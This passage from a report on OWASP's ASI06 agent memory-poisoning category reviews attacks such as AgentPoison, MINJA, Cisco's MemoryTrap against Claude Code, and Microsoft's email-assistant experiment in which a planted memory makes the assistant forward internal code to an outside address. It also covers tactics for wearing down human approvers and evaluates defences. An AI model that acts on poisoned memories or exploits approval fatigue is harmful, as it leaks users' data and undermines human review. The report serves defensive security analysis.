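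The draft also cited AgentPoison, which creates a backdoor in agents that retrieve stored material. According to innerloopai, the attacker needs to poison less than 0.1% of the store. At that rate, a store of 10,000 entries would contain fewer than ten poisoned ones, and a spot check of a hundred would probably find none. Ordinary use would not reveal the poison either, because, like the backdoor in Beck's third example, it has no visible effect until the right input arrives.

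MINJA, an attack that the draft does not cite, is the closest match for the travel booking scenario, in which the attacker is just a customer who talks to the agent. It needs only ordinary queries. innerloopai reports that in tests by MINJA's creators, the poison reached memory more than 95% of the time, and about three-quarters of later victim queries produced the corrupted behaviour. The gap between the two figures matters for defence because a false entry does not always do harm once it is stored, so controls on retrieval can still limit the harm after controls on writing have failed.

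### Version 1.1 of the Threats guide

OWASP updated the Threats guide in the same month and described version 1.1 as a minor revision "synchronised with our Top 10". T1 kept its number and definition, so the older name remains in use alongside ASI06.

The revision added two threats. T16, Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse, covers flaws in the standards that connect agents to tools and to one another. T17, Supply Chain Compromise, covers harmful components that a developer builds into an agent, such as models, libraries and tools. T16 corresponds closely to ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, and T17 to ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, which probably explains why OWASP added them.

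OWASP did not fully synchronise the Threats guide with the Agentic Top 10. The guide still states in one passage that OWASP has introduced no new supply chain threat, although T17 is in the table a few pages later. More importantly for memory poisoning, it still refers readers to LLM08:2025 for RAG security, while the Agentic Top 10 treats RAG poisoning as part of ASI06. OWASP also left the ban on automatic re-ingestion and the two-factor rule for retrieval out of T1's controls. The nine guidelines include those two measures but not truth-checking or lineage, so a team that works from only one of the documents will miss some controls.

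## 2026: how practitioners used and judged ASI06

When OWASP launched the Agentic Top 10, it said large companies were already using its earlier guidance. According to OWASP, Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures refers to the Threats guide, an NVIDIA paper draws heavily on OWASP's separate threat-modelling guide, and AWS and Microsoft products refer to the Threats guide or incorporate it.

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) refers to the Threats guide only briefly, listing it among thirteen related works that influenced the taxonomy. Its entry on memory poisoning does not cite T1, and it treats poisoned knowledge bases as a separate failure, whereas ASI06 combines the two. Bryan, who led the taxonomy according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), later sat on the expert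 board that reviewed the Agentic Top 10.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, a 2025 NVIDIA paper, describes an AI-assisted method for finding and assessing risks and applies it to NVIDIA's own research assistant. OWASP's claim about this paper is about the threat-modelling guide, so it is weak evidence that anyone used T1. Both papers came out before ASI06, so neither can show that anyone adopted it.

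A later comparison, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), is more favourable. It scores security frameworks on roughly 190 items and ranks OWASP's agentic guidance first, with 65.3% coverage and a combined score of 0.500, against 0.449 for the runner-up. OWASP earned the top mark on only 14.5% of the items. The scores measure what the documents cover, so a high rank doesn't show that a framework makes agents safer.

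Security companies took up the label quickly, and it has given people a common heading for tests and checklists. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* matches the entries to the company's own product. Prediction Guard's *Red Teaming Agentic AI* is more useful because it uses the entries as test categories and reports a poor result for the company's own product, which blocked only 33% of the ASI06 attacks. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, August 2026) turns each entry into controls, detection ideas and checkpoints for managers.

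### Microsoft's experiments

The Microsoft taxonomy's experiment matters more here than its citation. Bryan, Severi and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and let it decide what to save to memory and when to consult it. They first sent it an email whose hidden purpose was to make it remember to forward messages about internal code to an outside address. They then sent thirty ordinary emails. The assistant should have answered ten of these, ignored ten and notified the user about ten. The ten that needed an answer all concerned internal code.

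The assistant forwarded four of the ten. In the other six cases, it had not checked its memory before replying. When the researchers changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check, the attack's success rate rose above 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the problem.

The experiment shows that a developer can increase the danger just by making an agent use its memory more reliably. The poison also arrived in something the assistant read, the route OWASP left out of its description of T1. With only ten target emails and one undefended test system, the experiment cannot show how often such attacks succeed elsewhere.

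Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a further year of red teaming, in which the company's staff attack AI systems to find weaknesses. They found memory poisoning "at high frequency", often combined with indirect prompt injection, though Microsoft gives no counts. They exploited weaknesses in human approval most consistently, by wearing users down with repeated requests or splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. This is a problem for ASI06 because its guidelines rely on people to review high-risk actions. Microsoft recommends separating combined actions before asking for approval, and writing the request from the agent's tool calls instead of the agent's description of them.

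Later that month, Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) described the company's controls for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers look for prompt injection and remove it before Copilot saves a memory. Another check compares each explicit memory write with what the user wanted, and an audit log records every update. These controls resemble several ASI06 guidelines, but Microsoft does not mention OWASP. It could have developed them independently, so the resemblance does not show that ASI06 influenced Copilot.

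### A developer applies the nine guidelines

Velida's March 2026 review is better evidence of use because he checked a working system, his health-tracking agent Biotrackr, against every guideline. Biotrackr answers questions about activity, sleep, weight and food.

The design already met a good part of the list. It encrypted its data, gave the agent access to only one database account, and kept each conversation in its own partition. The agent could not change its own standing instructions, and it began each conversation with a clean context unless the user reopened an old one. It saved its written answers without the raw health data behind them, and fetched that data again when a conversation resumed. This last choice is probably the most valuable, because the agent then has a fresh reading from the source alongside any false figure in an old answer.

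Velida also found gaps. Nothing scanned messages before the software saved them, old conversations never expired, and messages had no trust scores. He had no alerts for suspicious activity, no snapshots and no tests with poisoned conversations. He also noted that all sessions shared a temporary store of tool results, which could carry one user's data into another's session.

He accepted some of these gaps because he is the only user. He wrote that the shared store would be a real concern with many users, and that trust scores are not critical when the same person writes and reads the conversations. He first said expiry hardly mattered at his level of use, but later called it the biggest gap.

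The single-user argument is sound for attacks by other users. It is weaker if hostile text can reach the agent through a tool, because the agent might repeat that text in an answer, and the software would save the answer. Velida did not test attacks on Biotrackr before or after the review, so his account shows that the guidelines can help a developer find gaps, but not how much safer closing those gaps would make the agent.

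### Two cases from 2026

In May 2026, a co-lead of the ASI06 entry who works at Cisco used MemoryTrap, a Cisco finding, as an example of the category. Cisco showed that a hostile software package could rewrite the memory files and settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when a user let the agent install it. The changes affected other projects and survived a restart. In Cisco's demonstration, the poisoned agent advised a user to keep a secret access key in the project's source code and gave no warning.

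Claude Code had been loading the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model treats as most authoritative. Anthropic removed user memories from that prompt in version 2.1.50. The change gives a poisoned memory less authority but does not stop an attacker from writing one. OWASP's co-lead called it the right fix for the attack path Cisco had found.

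Anthropic also told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position has some merit, because a package that can run code as the user can already do a great deal of damage without touching the agent's memory. One could reasonably file the case under ASI04, the supply chain entry. The argument for ASI06 is that the poisoned memory keeps producing bad advice in projects unrelated to the package.

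In the second case, Microsoft reported in February 2026 that ordinary businesses were putting hidden requests behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including some in health and finance.

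Microsoft counted attempts and said that their effect varied between assistants and over time. It classified them under MITRE's memory poisoning technique and did not mention ASI06. The attempts fit ASI06 well, because outside text enters long-term memory and biases later answers, but this classification is an inference from OWASP's definition.

The case also shows a problem with source labels. The prompt arrives as if the user had typed it, so simple labeling would mark the user as its source and the prompt as highly trusted. To label it correctly, the software would have to record that the text came from a link.

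### Agent Memory Guard

OWASP's tool for this category, Agent Memory Guard, sits between an agent and its memory and checks everything the agent writes or reads. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes five kinds of check: for phrases typical of prompt injection, for secrets and personal data, for changes to protected entries, for entries of unusual size, and for edits to values that should never change. A policy file determines whether the software allows the entry, removes part of it, sets it aside or blocks it. The tool records each decision and can restore an earlier snapshot.

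On its download page, OWASP calls the tool the reference implementation for ASI06, but OWASP's *Other Projects* places it in the Incubator, the level for experimental projects whose ideas are "still being proven".

The project reports that the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5% recall) and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples (100% precision). The developers selected the attacks by hand. Two of the three missed attacks were access keys slightly longer than the tool was built to detect, and the third was an entry just under the size limit. The percentages for each category imply that there were 12 tests for leaked data, 5 for unusual size, and 23 for prompt injection and protected entries together.

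Detecting 37 of 40 attacks is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 80% to 98%, and raising no false alarms on 15 harmless samples is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as one in five. These ranges assume random sampling, but the samples were not random, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 memory writes are attacks, and the tool catches 92.5% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about nine attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so its precision would be around 8%. A test in which most samples are attacks cannot reveal this problem.

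The test's omissions matter more than its small size. None of its four categories covers a plain false statement, such as the claim that chartered flights are free. The developers also left protection for vector databases to a later version, although RAG poisoning was the first example in Beck's draft of ASI06. The benchmark is a reasonable check that the detectors work as intended, but it does not show that the tool stops 92.5% of memory poisoning. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory* was too generous in calling the results "meaningful" without mentioning how small the test was.

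Vaishnavi Gudur, who created the tool, told Help Net Security that the current detectors are "a first layer" and acknowledged that attackers could disguise text to get past some of them. The project later reported 94.2% detection for version 0.3.0 in a GitHub discussion, *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*. A commenter there replied that teams need a second defence for memories that get past the scanner.

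### Tests of screening and provenance

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) is the strongest test of such defences. It examines Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops, and the results are not favourable to Aegis.

The test used 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it as fact. One exchange gave a user's number of playlists as 15 instead of 20. The 360 false memories contained no instructions and made up about 1.2% of the agent's memory store, but they reduced its accuracy from 85% to 30%.

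Aegis screens each new memory in four stages. In a separate test, this screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections, but it refused none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that a better scanner would not help much without an outside source to check the text against. OWASP left this kind of truth-checking out of the ASI06 guidelines.

The second defence was provenance. Aegis ranks memories by adding a trust score to a similarity score, much as the last ASI06 guideline suggests. The default weights were 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust. The user's own conversations had a trust level of 0.7 and outside material had 0, so a genuine memory gained 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 points. An attacker could cancel that advantage with a similarity lead of 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories echoed the wording of the questions and had a lead of 0.32, so the defence made no measurable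 difference.

Karunanidhi then raised the weight of trust to 0.35 and lowered that of similarity to 0.45. An attacker now needed a lead of 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But in another run with no attack, where the genuine answers came from outside sources, the new weights reduced accuracy from 86% to 4% because the software never retrieved a memory that contained an answer.

Multiplying the two scores, as in the earlier example of the planted fare, would not avoid this. An accurate outside memory with a match of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.2 also scores 0.18, so it ranks below a barely relevant entry with a match of 0.21 and a trust score of 0.9, which scores 0.189. Karunanidhi proposes limiting the share of retrieved memories that may come from untrusted sources, so that these memories neither dominate the context nor disappear from it. Nobody has tested this in Aegis yet.

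The experiment covers one memory system, and the run with only outside evidence was deliberately extreme. The attacker was also unusually weak and could not adjust the false memories after seeing what worked. A more persistent attacker would probably do better.

Provenance worked much better in *Forget to Improve* (2026), a study of small models running on a user's own device. Attacks succeeded nearly 80% of the time without a provenance check and never with one. The check worked so well because every planted entry came with an untrusted source, and it was less effective when the attacker could forge the source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), which cites ASI06 by name, supports using provenance over judgements based on the text alone. A false statement can get a high trust score because it is worded confidently, so the software should cap that score at the source's trust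 score.

All of this depends on the label staying correct, and Louck confirms in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) that an agent can lose the label when summarising a web page. OWASP's guidelines on provenance and on self-reinforcing memory therefore depend on each other. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), Dash and colleagues recommend a simpler first step, which is to define narrowly what the agent may store.

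Defences also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran four of them on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Using all four together added 4.5% to the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The defence that performed worst was a filter that asked a model to judge each memory when it was retrieved. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 of these decisions found a good reason for only two. Another of the four, a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", added no overhead and never raised a false alarm. Velida proposed a very similar search for Biotrackr.

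### Overlapping labels

The breadth of ASI06 has caused some confusion in practice. Velida links it to sensitive information disclosure in the LLM Top 10, while PointGuard AI names three other entries. *Protecting LangChain agent memory from poisoning attacks*, in which Agent Memory Guard's creator introduces the tool to developers, cites insecure output handling and sensitive information disclosure instead of ASI06, with numbers from the 2023 list. All of these links are defensible, but a company that counts its risks by OWASP number could record the same weakness several times.

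The LLM Top 10 of August 2026 adds to the overlap. According to SC Media, its entry on vector and embedding weaknesses now covers the technology behind AI memory as well as RAG. Another entry, on hidden context exposure, covers material that the model receives but the user should not see, such as system prompts and tool descriptions. That material can include saved memories, as it did in Claude Code before Anthropic's fix. The LLM Top 10 is for applications built on language models and the other list is for agents, but most agents are also applications of that kind.

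Microsoft's updated taxonomy, like MITRE's scheme, uses narrower labels than ASI06. It has a separate category for session context contamination, in which an attacker plants information early in a long task to bias later steps.

Vendor involvement is another reason for caution. A co-lead from Cisco presented Cisco's research as a clear example of the co-lead's own category, and companies that sell agent security benefit when customers worry about the risks on OWASP's list. OWASP cites the breadth of its review as an assurance of quality. Its expert board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco and Oracle, and hundreds of others contributed. A group this broad makes it hard for one company to shape an entry around its product, but it offers less protection against an interest that many of the companies share, such as treating a risk as something to solve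 with another security tool.

OWASP published further practical guidance related to the entry in November 2026 with *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for people who build and defend agents. It includes runtime protection and assurance testing. Testing was the part most clearly missing from Playbook 2, and Karunanidhi's results suggest that any such test should include both a false memory with no instruction in it and a true memory from an untrusted source.
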